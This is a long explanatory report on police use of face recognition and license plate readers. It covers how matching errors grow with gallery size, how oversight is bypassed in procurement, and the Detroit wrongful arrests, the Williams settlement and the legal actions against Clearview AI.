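# Face Recognition and License Plate Readers Sold to Police: How Oversight Fails and What Has Changed It

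## What police buy, how it works and who is meant to check it

Police departments in the United States and Europe use commercial software, mostly face recognition and license plate readers, to recognize people and vehicles in pictures. Face recognition turns a face image into a set of numbers and ranks stored faces by how closely their numbers match. A license plate reader is a camera system that reads passing plates and stores each one with the time, the place and a description of the vehicle. A department may buy a system outright, pay for it by the year, receive it as a gift, or ask another agency that has one to run a search.

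At least 3,750 state and local agencies and 20 federal ones report using face recognition, but only 15 states had a law on police use of it in early 2025, according to Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*. The first known wrongful arrest related to face recognition came in 2020, according to *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognize faces in low-resolution pictures. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, name nine people who were wrongly arrested after software returned their face, police put them in a photo lineup, and a witness mistakenly picked them. The complaint about plate readers is different, because they record where ordinary people drive and officers in distant agencies can search the records.

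### From a photograph to a name

An investigator starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a shop's security camera. The software finds the face, straightens and crops it, and runs it through a neural network that converts it into a template, a list of numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The software has already converted a gallery of stored faces, such as booking photographs or driver's license pictures, into templates. It compares the probe's template with those in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score.

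*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the scientist who presents the face recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two ways to configure the software. The owner can set a similarity threshold, a score below which the software reports no match, or set the threshold to zero and have the software return a fixed number of faces, such as eight, in order of score. Police investigations typically use the zero setting, which produces a full list of candidates whether or not the wanted person is in the gallery. When he is absent, every face on the list is wrong, so Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in that case at 100 percent. Even when the threshold is above zero, the user may be able to lower it. In Grother's sketch of the product sold by Clearview AI, a company whose gallery consists of photographs gathered from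 the web, a search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, but the user may then lower it to 42 and get two leads.

The rest of the process depends on a person who looks at the list and decides whether any candidate is the person in the probe. People do this badly with strangers' faces. Argueta and colleagues cite an experiment in which professional examiners, given the eight most similar passport photographs out of more than a million, detected the right person about 70 percent of the time. They also cite evidence that better algorithms make the reviewer's job harder, because the wrong faces on the list resemble the probe more closely. Grother rates current software far above humans at comparing unfamiliar faces, so the reviewer is less accurate than the software being checked. He says people may still do better with faces they know well, with twins and siblings if the pictures are good enough,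 and at ruling a candidate out for certain, for example by finding a small feature in one picture that the other lacks. Police policies usually class any candidate who survives the review as an investigative lead, which officers may follow up but which does not by itself justify an arrest.

### Why a bigger gallery finds better lookalikes

Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. That is a respectable rate. Apple claims about the same for unlocking a phone with Face ID, and Cuellar and colleagues give it as an example rate for face recognition, against one in a thousand for fingerprint examiners. Now search a gallery of 10 million people for someone who is not in it. The expected number of wrong candidates above the threshold is

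10,000,000 × 0.000001 = 10.

If a face recognition system wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a police search that makes 10 million comparisons will return about ten innocent people on average. The chance that it returns none is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or roughly 1 in 22,000. The same error rate is excellent for unlocking a phone, which only compares one face with the owner's.

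Grother applies the same formula to a small gallery. If a casino keeps 500 known cheats on file and uses software with the one-in-a-million rate, each visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off a false alarm, so 10,000 daily visitors would set off five. In live face recognition, software continuously checks camera footage and alerts police when a listed person passes. Like the casino's system, it compares a very large number of faces with a short list.

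The estimate of ten false matches rests on several assumptions, some of which make the software look better than it is and others worse. It assumes that every pair of strangers is equally likely to match, which is false for twins, siblings and (as NIST's figures below show) whole groups of people. It assumes that each gallery photograph shows a different person. It also assumes that the algorithm searches by making 10 million separate comparisons, but Grother notes that some algorithms instead hold their false alarm rate roughly constant as the gallery grows. Finally, it assumes that the threshold stays the same. An owner who raises the threshold for a large gallery gets fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

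With good photographs, a strict threshold now causes few missed matches. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, an undated page by a Lithuanian vendor about its NIST results, covers a test that searched mugshots against a gallery of 12 million. The best algorithm missed the right person in 0.12 percent of searches, at a threshold that produced a false match in 0.3 percent of searches for people not in the gallery. By the same formula, the 0.3 percent rate works out to one false match in about 4 billion comparisons. The figure of ten wrong candidates therefore does not predict how a leading product will perform with a strict threshold and a clear picture, but it is a fair warning about weaker products and loose thresholds. A candidate list without a threshold has no such limit on false matches.

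Argueta and colleagues tested how lookalikes found by an algorithm affect witnesses. They had 104 Notre Dame students study photographs of a man until they could sort his pictures from other men's, then showed them lineups of six faces. In some lineups, the researchers replaced the man with the most similar other face the algorithm found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police booking photographs. Students picked the innocent lookalike in 8.2 percent of lineups with the smallest gallery, 8.7 percent with the middle one and 20.2 percent with the largest. Students who chose someone were also slightly more confident with the largest gallery than with the middle one, but not significantly more confident than with the smallest.

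Only the largest gallery made a difference, and it came from a later release of the photograph collection than the other two. The researchers also used only Black men's faces, because the collection had more pictures of them than of any other group. But real galleries hold from tens of millions to more than 70 billion images, so the effect seems unlikely to stop at 24,000. Indiana has acted on this risk with a law, in effect since 2026, that bars police from holding a lineup for a suspect identified by face recognition unless they have other evidence against that person.

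### What the NIST tests measure

NIST runs the main public tests of face recognition. Companies submit software, and NIST runs it on images the companies never see and publishes the error rates. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a large supplier to governments, announced top performance in the latest round of the search test. Face recognition has improved sharply. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery of 12 million other people and searched with later pictures of himself, including one in full profile and one with his head pitched 55 degrees. The search ranked him first with a high score. He also tested algorithms on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match the photographs, while two from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly.

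A police department that bought its software in 2014 and never renewed it still has the old error rates, and Grother lists "use of legacy algorithm" among the risks. A good NIST score also does not show what a department has bought. The tests are not a certification, and *The Critics Were Wrong*, a 2020 paper from the think tank ITIF, points out that NIST also tests algorithms that no company has put on sale.

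Face recognition has become more accurate overall, but its error rates still differ between groups of people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* traces the differences in missed matches largely to bad photography, such as poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a tall person. False match rates differ between groups even in pristine photos, and one cause can be too few people from a group in the algorithm's training data. NIST mostly uses country or region of birth as a proxy for race.

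At a single fixed threshold, an Innovatrics algorithm from 2023 wrongly matched two Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons. The rate was about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. These comparisons were between strangers of the same sex, age group and country of birth, who are the hardest to tell apart. For searches of a whole gallery, Grother reports a false alarm rate of 1 in 16 for East Asian women and one of about 1 in 1,300 for East European men. Age also affects how often algorithms miss a match. In a test with a gallery of 1.6 million airport photographs, one algorithm failed to find 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men whose stored photographs were taken ten years earlier, in their early teens.

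A gallery can magnify such a gap. In Grother's example, the gallery holds 20,000 people from one group, with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 among themselves, and 80,000 from another, with a rate of 1 in 10 million. Searching for 1,000 people from each group who are not in the gallery produces about 200 false matches in the smaller group and 8 in the larger. In American police work the gallery is often a mugshot file, so groups over-represented in past arrests are also over-represented among the possible false matches.

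ITIF interprets NIST's 2019 results more favorably. It points out that in searches, some of the most accurate algorithms had no detectable differences in false matches between groups, and most algorithms missed Black men less often than white men. Both points are true, but NIST also reported in its summary that the majority of algorithms showed differences between groups. A police department cannot tell which of these findings apply to it unless it knows which algorithm and version it runs, and at what threshold.

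### Why surveillance stills are another matter

Face recognition systems do best in NIST tests on mugshots and portraits, which are frontal and evenly lit, with the face filling the frame. A still from a ceiling camera has few of these qualities. *Peepers & Pixels* emphasizes the number of pixels between the eyes, which falls with distance from the camera, and notes that low counts can make even leading systems perform significantly worse. Poor images also weaken match scores. NIST (2019) reported that in at least 5 percent of images, the right person often still ranked first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide.

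Cuellar and colleagues tested how picture quality affects face recognition, using artificial faces so that they could change one factor at a time. They generated 50,000 faces, drew galleries of 167 from them, and searched the galleries with pictures they had blurred, shrunk, turned, or made too bright or too dark. Blur and low resolution increased missed matches the most, but false matches peaked when the picture was close to its original quality, perhaps because a clear picture also raises the similarity scores of different people. Error rates were higher for women and Black people, and highest for Black women. Even so, the researchers judge the software substantially more accurate than many traditional forensic methods and would keep it as an investigative tool, with validation and regulation.

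Cuellar and colleagues' finding about false matches should not reassure anyone searching with a poor image. Grother reports the opposite for extremely small images, where a face of 32 by 24 pixels can score high against a larger picture of someone else. The two results are compatible because Cuellar and colleagues tested one open-source algorithm on 167 faces, which offer few lookalikes, whereas Grother describes anomalies that appear when an image falls outside what the network was built to handle. A detective with a blurred picture therefore faces a higher chance that the right person is missing from the list and, with some products, a higher chance that the wrong person gets a high score.

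### How a license plate reader works

A license plate reader's camera sits on a pole or patrol car and photographs each passing vehicle, usually with infrared light so the plate stands out at night. Software finds the plate and reads its characters. Newer systems also record the vehicle's make, color and type, and details such as a roof rack or bumper sticker, so an officer can search for a white pickup with a ladder without knowing its plate number. Miller (2026) reports in *Flock Cameras Track More Than Your License Plate, And They're Spreading Fast* that residents and activists are concerned about privacy and security.

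A license plate reader checks each plate against a hotlist and sends an alert if it finds a match. The hotlist may combine the FBI's file of stolen vehicles with state lists and plates that local officers have added. Alerts can be wrong when the list is out of date or the software misreads a character. In San Francisco in 2009, a reader misread a 3 as a 7 on Denise Green's Lexus. The result matched the plate of a stolen truck, and officers held her at gunpoint before anyone compared the number with the plate on her car.

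The system also stores each reading, whether or not it triggers an alert. The retention period, or time before deletion, varies widely. New Hampshire allows three minutes for plates that trigger no alert, while a month or more is common elsewhere. Police can search stored records to find out where a car was last Tuesday, for example. This use has the widest reach because departments share their records. In a network search, an agency queries plate records collected by other agencies' cameras across a state or the whole country.

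Flock Safety, a leading American vendor, describes its controls in *Flock Aligns License Plate Reader Technology with State-Specific Legal Frameworks* (2026). The company keeps an audit log of who searched, when and for what stated reason. It keeps federal agencies out of automatic sharing. In states that restrict the use of plate data for immigration or abortion cases, it hides cameras from searches that indicate such a purpose. That filter depends on what the officer enters, so it would miss an immigration search labeled only "investigation." Flock Safety has also introduced fixed offense categories to narrow this gap.

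### How a system arrives without a public decision

Large public purchases normally go through competitive bids and a vote of the elected council. Recognition systems often skip both because they cost little to start. Flock has charged around $3,000 per camera per year, so a small town's first ten cameras can fall under the sum that requires a bid. Approval thresholds can matter in large cities too. In 2025, after Denver's council rejected a two-year Flock extension, the mayor's office kept the cameras running under an extension priced at $498,500, just below the $500,000 at which contracts go to the council.

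Federal grants keep the cost out of the local budget, which removes much of the debate over buying the equipment. Julia Angwin and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2012 that the Department of Homeland Security had given local police more than $50 million for plate readers over five years, with recipients ranging from Los Angeles to Crisp County, Georgia, population 23,000. When a council votes on such money at all, it is usually deciding whether to accept a grant, and few councils turn one down.

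Police can avoid a council vote by accepting technology as a gift, often through a police foundation, a private charity that raises money for one department. In 2007 the Los Angeles police wanted software from Palantir that could link crime reports with data from cameras and plate readers. Buying it would have required public meetings and council approval. Ali Winston and Darwin Bond Graham reported for ProPublica in 2014 that the Los Angeles Police Foundation instead obtained $200,000 from the retailer Target, bought the software and donated it.

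Purchasing cooperatives are the most routine and least noticed way for police to buy this equipment. One public body runs a competition and signs a contract that other governments may then join without holding their own competition. Sourcewell, a public agency in Minnesota, has such a contract with Axon, which sells police body cameras and a patrol-car camera that reads license plates. Joining saves a small department work, but if its town is outside Minnesota, the competition took place in another state, where nobody asked whether the town wanted the cameras.

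Police can use some of these systems without buying them. Vendors offer officers free trials, as Clearview AI did, and run pilots, as Flock did with federal agencies. A detective whose department owns no face recognition can send a photo to the state police for a search, or receive alerts from a private camera operator. This borrowed access leaves no contract in the department's files.

### What vendors keep secret, and from whom

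A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In face recognition, the trade secrets are the trained network and the methods around it. Grother's diagrams show the vendors' intellectual property in finding the face, extracting the template and comparing the scores. State public records laws generally exempt trade secrets, so a resident who asks for a contract or manual may receive it with passages blacked out.

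Contracts often go further, with confidentiality clauses that may cover prices, manuals and training material, and may require the department to warn the vendor of any records request so that the vendor can object. Some clauses have also restricted what the department itself can say. In 2014 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published terms of use from the plate reader company Vigilant Solutions that barred police users from publicizing its database without the company's written consent. The stated aim was to stop them from cooperating with the media.

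Secrecy about the code is easier to defend than secrecy about performance. NIST tests algorithms without learning how they work and publishes their error rates. A department could likewise disclose the product's version, its threshold, the size of the gallery and the number of searches without revealing anything a competitor could copy.

Several public bodies could ask for these facts, but each normally sees only a part of them.

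| Body | What it normally sees | What it normally misses |
|---|---|---|
| City council or county board | Contracts and grants above a set amount, often in a batch of routine items | Trials, small orders, some gifts, searches by another agency |
| State legislature | Bills, testimony, and any reports that a statute requires | Individual purchases |
| Auditor or inspector general | Contracts, use policies (the department's written rules) and audit logs, after the fact | Searches that nobody logged, or logged with a vague reason |
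| Prosecutor | The case file that police send | A face search that police left out of the file |
| Court | What the parties raise in a charged case or a lawsuit | Searches that led to no charge |

Courts are the best equipped of the five to force an answer, since a judge can order a department to produce records. But they get involved last, after an arrest, and only if somebody mentions the software. Cuellar and colleagues note that police often use face recognition without telling defendants or their lawyers.

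City councils are the first check, and some have expanded their oversight. Oakland, California, adopted an ordinance in 2018 that requires city departments to get the council's approval before acquiring surveillance technology. The rule also applies to grants, donations and agreements to use another organization's equipment or data, so it covers most of the ways a department could otherwise get a system without the council knowing.

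## Detroit: three wrongful arrests and a settlement that rewrote the rules

In a public vote in 2017, the Detroit City Council approved a two-year, $1 million contract for police face recognition software, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. The vendor was DataWorks Plus, a South Carolina company. The contract set no rules for using the software, and officers ran searches without a written policy for nearly two years. The city later renewed the contract and had spent about $2.4 million by 2022.

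In 2019, under heavy public criticism, Chief James Craig proposed a face recognition policy, which the Board of Police Commissioners, the department's civilian oversight body, approved. It limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions and banned them on live video and at protests. An analyst had to verify each match and a supervisor had to approve it. A match could serve only as a lead, never as the sole basis for an arrest. Officers who broke the rules could lose their jobs, and the department had to send the board weekly reports.

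Detroit police are known to have arrested three innocent people, all of them Black, after false matches: Michael Oliver, Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff. They arrested Woodruff more than three years after the board approved the policy.

### Robert Williams and the stolen watches

In 2018 a security camera recorded a man stealing watches from Shinola's downtown Detroit store. Police ran a still from the grainy footage through face recognition, which returned an old driver's license photo of Williams. They then showed a Shinola employee six photographs, including that one, and asked which man was in the video. The employee, who had not been there during the theft and knew the thief only from the video, picked Williams.

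The employee had compared the same footage with the same photograph as the software, so his choice added no new evidence of who had been in the store. But on paper, the detective now had both a match and an identification. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Williams's lawyers alleged that the detective misled the magistrate who approved the warrant by leaving important facts out of his application.

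Officers arrested Williams in January 2020 at his home in the suburb of Farmington Hills, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. The board had approved its policy by then, but only after the search that produced his name. Prosecutors dropped the case, and the police later called their work "shoddy." According to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all*, Williams at first wanted only an apology and a change in policy. After getting neither to his satisfaction, he sued in April 2021 and settled in June 2024.

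### Michael Oliver and the red hoodie

Oliver was arrested about six months before Williams, although Williams's arrest drew national attention first. On May 5, 2019, someone snatched a phone, and a cell phone video caught part of the theft. A detective took a still from the video. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* describes the still as distorted, showing a dark-skinned man in a red hoodie whose face was not clear. Face recognition returned Oliver, then 27, as a possible match. Officers stopped him on his way to work on July 31 and jailed him for more than two days. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented Williams, lists Oliver's full tattoo sleeves as a visible difference from the man in the picture. Oliver said he lost his job because of the arrest, Fortune (2023) reported.

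Oliver sued in 2020, and he and Williams named the same detective as a defendant. The city argued in a motion that an eyewitness identification is enough for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, and that a state court had already ruled against Oliver on that point. The city withdrew the motion in March 2024 while settlement talks continued, and paid him $110,000.

### Why a lineup of lookalikes is not independent evidence

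A lineup is useful only if witnesses rarely pick an innocent suspect. In an ordinary investigation, police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to his face, such as a fingerprint or a tip. They put his photo among five others, called fillers, that fit the witness's description about as well as his does. If he is innocent, a witness who guesses will pick him about one time in six.

A face search removes that protection. The suspect is in the lineup because his face resembles the culprit's more closely than thousands or millions of others do, while the fillers need only fit a general description. An innocent suspect is then likely to look more like the culprit than any of the fillers do, and the witness's task is to find the closest lookalike. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, calls the result "a rigged lineup."

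The lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues gives a sense of the size of the effect: students picked the innocent lookalike 8.2 percent of the time with the smallest gallery and 20.2 percent with the largest. Suppose that witnesses pick the right man 60 percent of the time when he is in the lineup, and that half of all face recognition leads are correct. The chance that a picked suspect is guilty is then

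0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.082) = 88 percent with the smaller gallery, and

0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.202) = 75 percent with the larger one.

So with the larger gallery, one in four picked suspects would be innocent. If only one lead in five is correct, which is plausible when pictures are poor or the culprit is not in the gallery, the chance that a picked suspect is guilty falls to 43 percent. The 60 percent and the shares of correct leads are assumptions, but the direction of the result does not depend on them.

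The ACLU of Maryland made the same point to the officials drafting the state's police policy, asking them to rule that a lineup cannot count as the additional evidence required after a face recognition match. Detroit's 2019 policy had no such rule.

### Porcha Woodruff and the carjacking

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) gives the fullest account of Woodruff's case. On January 29, 2023, a man told police that he had spent several hours with a woman he did not know, and that a man she had met up with then took his car at gunpoint. He thought the woman might have drugged him. The next day a woman returned his phone to a gas station, and a camera there recorded her.

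On February 1 the detective in charge sent stills from that video for a face search. The woman in the stills wore a hat that hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The search produced 73 candidates, which an investigator narrowed to one, Woodruff. An analyst reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it. The city said the investigator had FBI training in comparing faces, but Judge Judith Levy found no evidence of how he had eliminated the other 72.

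Police also had a lead that did not come from the software. On February 2 they arrested a man driving the stolen car. He looked at a picture of the woman, called her Trinidad, and said he and she were Facebook friends. The victim also knew her as Trinidad.

The next day the victim picked Woodruff from a photo lineup. He said he was relying on the hours he had spent with the woman. The detective then wrote the warrant request. A police captain approved it, a prosecutor authorized it and a magistrate signed it.

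Officers arrested Woodruff on February 16. She was eight months pregnant and had a large rose tattoo on her right arm, which did not match the victim's description or the video. The detective saw at once that she had the wrong woman, but later testified that the decision to keep Woodruff in custody was above her authority because the warrant was valid. At the arraignment, the detective told the magistrate that Woodruff was the wrong woman, and the magistrate set a $100,000 personal bond. Woodruff left the detention center that evening and went to the hospital, where staff treated her for contractions. The charges ended on March 7. The prosecutor's office told reporters that it dropped them because the victim did not appear in court, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

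The "lead only" rule did not prevent Woodruff's arrest because it banned only arrests based on a match alone. The detective also had an eyewitness, who appeared to corroborate the match. Five people approved the investigator's lead or the resulting warrant, but none of them had to ask whether anything other than Woodruff's face tied her to the crime.

In August 2023 Chief James White, Craig's successor, said the software had done what it was designed to do and blamed the detective. According to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*, he said the lineup had included the photo that the software matched, which was like putting "a suspect's twin in a lineup." He announced that officers could no longer put matched photos in lineups, that two captains would review warrants in face recognition cases, and that an officer outside the investigation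 would run each lineup.

The court record contradicts the chief about the photo. Another detective had built the lineup with a different picture of Woodruff, a 2015 mug shot, and the victim picked her anyway because she resembled the suspect in that photo too. Banning the matched photo from the lineup would not have prevented her arrest, but requiring other evidence before putting her in one would have.

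### What the courts decided

Woodruff's suit ended differently from the other two. The city left the case by agreement in November 2024, so the detective was the only remaining defendant. In August 2025 Levy granted the detective summary judgment, ruling that no reasonable jury could find against her, so there would be no trial.

Woodruff's lawyer had argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her house would have shown that she was pregnant. Levy replied that a court judges a warrant by the officer's written request, and that the lawyer had cited no law requiring an officer to keep investigating when she knows of no evidence of innocence. To win, Woodruff had to show that the detective had left out something important, deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth. The detective had read a criminal history that listed a tattoo and had seen none in the video. Levy wrote that omitting this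 discrepancy may have been negligent, but she did not consider it important enough, since the tattoo could have been small, faded or out of sight.

Levy did not rule on the central question, whether the face match had tainted the lineup and so left the warrant without probable cause. The ACLU had argued in a brief that it had, but Woodruff's lawyer told the judge that he was not adopting the argument. Levy called the argument compelling, but added that the detective would probably have had qualified immunity in any case. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had made clear that their conduct was unlawful, and nobody had cited such a case. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the city had offered Woodruff a settlement before the ruling, but that the two sides did not agree. Her lawyer said he would appeal.

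A federal judge in Kentucky has since gone further in a simpler case. On November 6, 2026, S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested for check fraud. Osorio alleges that the detective relied solely on a face match. Meredith held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," and he denied the detective immunity at this stage, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Florence, like Detroit, had a policy that treated matches only as leads. Meredith's reasoning would not necessarily help a plaintiff like Woodruff, because the detective in her case could point to a witness.

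### What the settlement requires

Williams's settlement addresses the problem the courts left open. Its terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), which attaches the rewritten police directives on face recognition and lineups. The city admitted no liability. The payment amount is redacted, but it was $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

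Several of the rules would have blocked a particular step in one of the three arrests.

| What happened | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Police searched for a shoplifter (Williams) | Searches only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide and first-degree home invasion, much as in the 2019 policy |
| An employee who had not seen the theft viewed the lineup (Williams) | Only someone who saw the suspect in person may view one |
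| A detective submitted a distorted still (Oliver) | Examiners must reject unsuitable images and list any flaws in those they accept |
| A match alone put a person in a lineup (Woodruff) | A supervisor must first confirm independent, reliable evidence against that person |
| The lineup used an eight-year-old mug shot (Woodruff) | Photos must date from around the time of the crime |
| A match and a lineup led to a warrant (Woodruff) | Police need additional independent evidence, and two commanders must approve in writing |

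An officer who does not know which person is the suspect must now show the witness the photographs one at a time, so that the witness judges each one instead of choosing the closest match among six. The officer may not mention face recognition, and the witness must state how confident they are.

The paperwork matters too, because Levy judged Woodruff's warrant only by what the detective had written in it. Any warrant request must now include the lead report, with a printed warning that the result "will always be false" if the culprit has no photo in the gallery. Police must also disclose the original probe image, any edits to it, and how many other photos of the matched person were in the gallery. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) explains that the number of photos matters because a match looks much weaker if the gallery held six other pictures of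 the same man and the search returned none of them.

If police used face recognition at any stage of a case and prosecutors file charges, the police must give the prosecutors these reports. Defense lawyers may then get the reports from the prosecutor as potential evidence of innocence, but unlike New Jersey's rules, the settlement does not require the police to tell the defendant directly.

All officers get yearly training on both directives. Detectives in units that use the software must also learn how a search works and that studies have found the software less accurate for people with darker skin. The federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the department may not weaken the rules before then.

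The main weakness is that "independent reliable evidence" has no firm definition. The approval form has boxes for a DNA match, a fingerprint hit, phone records and witness statements, followed by three blank lines marked "other." A supervisor decides whether the evidence is good enough, and a careless one could still accept a vague witness statement, although they would have to sign for it.

### The unpublished audit

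The settlement also gave the department's own Civil Rights Division 180 days to review every case from February 2017 to August 10, 2023 in which a face recognition lead preceded an arrest or a warrant. For each case, the auditors had to record whether police had used a lineup and what independent evidence they had. If a case rested only on a lead, or only on a lead and a lineup, the department had to notify the prosecutor. The agreement did not require it to tell the person arrested or to publish the results.

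This review could uncover wrongful arrests that never became lawsuits. Mayor told reporters that people charged on a face match and a lineup often face significant pressure to plead guilty. A wrongly arrested person who pleaded guilty would not appear among Detroit's three known cases.

The department told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that it had completed the audit, but a spokesperson could not immediately provide a summary, and the findings remain unpublished. It also said it has no data on how often face recognition has led to an arrest or conviction. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the auditors would have had to list the arrests that followed a lead over more than six years.

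### Fewer searches, and what that proves

Detroit police now use the software far less often. The department submitted 115 requests in 2020. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports a peak of 136 searches in 2021, followed by 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. All nine were for Black men, and only one produced a lead.

The department credits the decline to its stricter rules, including changes it put into effect in August 2024 after the settlement. The August 2024 changes cannot explain the whole decline, because even if all 28 searches in 2024 took place before August, that would be four a month, less than half the 2023 rate. The decline began earlier, probably with the chief's new rules and the publicity around Woodruff's lawsuit in August 2023.

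The share of searches that produce a lead has fallen as well. In 2020, about 60 percent returned a possible match. If that rate still held, the probability of getting one lead or none from nine searches would be about 0.4 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Examiners may be rejecting weak candidates they would once have passed on, or detectives may now send only their hardest cases. The public figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

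The rules helped reduce the number of searches, which leaves fewer chances to accuse the wrong person. It is much harder to tell whether each remaining search is safer. Police ran 351 searches in 2020, 2021 and 2023 combined, and one is known to have led to a wrongful arrest, Woodruff's. At that rate, the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025 would have led to about 0.1 wrongful arrests, so a clean record over those two years is only weak evidence that each search became safer.

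Any harm from the decline is just as uncertain. If the software was helping to solve robberies and shootings, some of them may now go unsolved, but without figures on arrests or convictions nobody can say how many. The revised directive does require a yearly evaluation, including the number of cases in which the software helped.

The department still defends face recognition, telling BridgeDetroit that it "has its challenges" but is useful as one of several ways to identify a suspect. Craig said after Williams's arrest that the error "had nothing to do with the technology" and came from poor investigative work, according to One News Page's *Detroit says 'shoddy' work led to arrest tied to technology*. Better detective work would have prevented the arrest, but the software supplied the false lead, and Woodruff was arrested the same way despite a policy meant to prevent such arrests. The ACLU's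 lawyers call the new rules the best in the country but still think police should run no face recognition searches.

### Searches through the state police

Detroit says it has spent nothing on face recognition since 2022. It can still run searches through an agreement with the Michigan State Police, which keeps a statewide photo database. Local departments can send in a picture for a state examiner to compare against the database, or apply for a desktop tool that searches only mug shots and arrest photos. Under Detroit's directive, examiners start with mug shots. If they need more analysis to confirm a lead, a supervisor may approve a request to search the state's wider database.

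The department says its reports to the Board of Police Commissioners include these searches, so the count of nine should cover them. To check, BridgeDetroit asked the state police how many requests Detroit had made since 2020. The agency wanted $1,000 to produce the records. BridgeDetroit narrowed its request and was still waiting when it published its story. The board may not be able to check either. In *Is Detroit's police oversight board losing its power?*, Vincent and Corey (2026) reported in September that the board was losing access to evidence it needs to hold officers accountable.

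The settlement binds only Detroit. Other Michigan police departments can use the state's system, and Ramis Wadood, another of Williams's lawyers, says the problems Detroit had to fix are now appearing in cities, towns and counties across the state.

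## Fargo and Clearview AI: an arrest based on another department's search

Detroit's council at least voted on its software, but Fargo, North Dakota, had no contract to vote on because its police owned no face recognition software in 2025. A Fargo detective still obtained a warrant for Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Elizabethton, Tennessee, after police in neighboring West Fargo ran a search with Clearview AI's software. Lipps, who says she had never been to North Dakota, spent more than five months in jail.

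### A gallery collected from the web

Clearview, which Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded in 2017, copies photographs from public web pages, including social media, news sites and pages of booking photographs. It does not ask the people pictured or the websites for permission. An officer uploads a probe image, and the software returns similar faces, each with a link to the page it came from. Much of the product's value is in these links, because a page may give a name, a town or a list of friends. Unlike a mugshot gallery, Clearview's can include people who have never been arrested, such as someone who appears in a friend's holiday pictures.

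The company claimed 3 billion images in early 2020 and now claims more than 70 billion. The best algorithm in NIST's mugshot test, at a strict threshold, made one false match in about 4 billion comparisons. At that rate, a search of Clearview's gallery for someone who is not in it would return

70,000,000,000 ÷ 4,000,000,000 = 17.5

wrong pictures on average. The real number could be lower, because many of the pictures show the same people and the company can set a stricter threshold. It could also be higher, because an officer may be able to lower the threshold until something appears. Any wrong face that does come back is among the closest lookalikes on the public internet.

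Clearview first reached police through individual officers. Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in January 2020 that the company gave officers free thirty-day trials and encouraged those who liked the product to ask their departments to buy it. More than 600 agencies had started using it in the previous year. In 2021 BuzzFeed News published a list of 1,803 public agencies whose employees had tried or used Clearview by February 2020. Officials at many of them told the reporters they had not known their employees were using it.

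### What Illinois and Europe decided

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, the strictest American law of its kind, requires a company to get a person's written consent before it collects a scan of their face. The ACLU sued Clearview under the act in 2020, and they settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its gallery to most private companies nationwide. It also agreed not to sell to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years, until 2027. Clearview had to end free trials for officers whose employers had not approved them, but police in other states could still buy access.

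In March 2025, a federal judge approved a settlement in a second Illinois case, a class action for people whose faces Clearview had collected. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the settlement gives the class a 23 percent stake in the company, worth about $52 million at the valuation the parties used. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected because the agreement did nothing to stop the collection of faces and because the victims would now profit if the company grew.

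European regulators imposed larger penalties, but they had less effect. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The company has no office in the European Union and argues that EU law does not apply to it. The Austrian privacy group noyb, which filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in October 2025, said the company had ignored the fines. The EU now bans the untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases.

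Britain's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. Clearview contested the fine, and a tribunal overturned it in 2023, ruling that Clearview served only foreign police and security agencies, whose work British data law does not cover. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. It ruled that having foreign governments as customers does not exempt a private company from the law, and that Clearview's processing relates to monitoring the behavior of people in Britain. The case went back to the lower tribunal, which must still decide whether the fine was justified.

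### Canada's finding against the buyer

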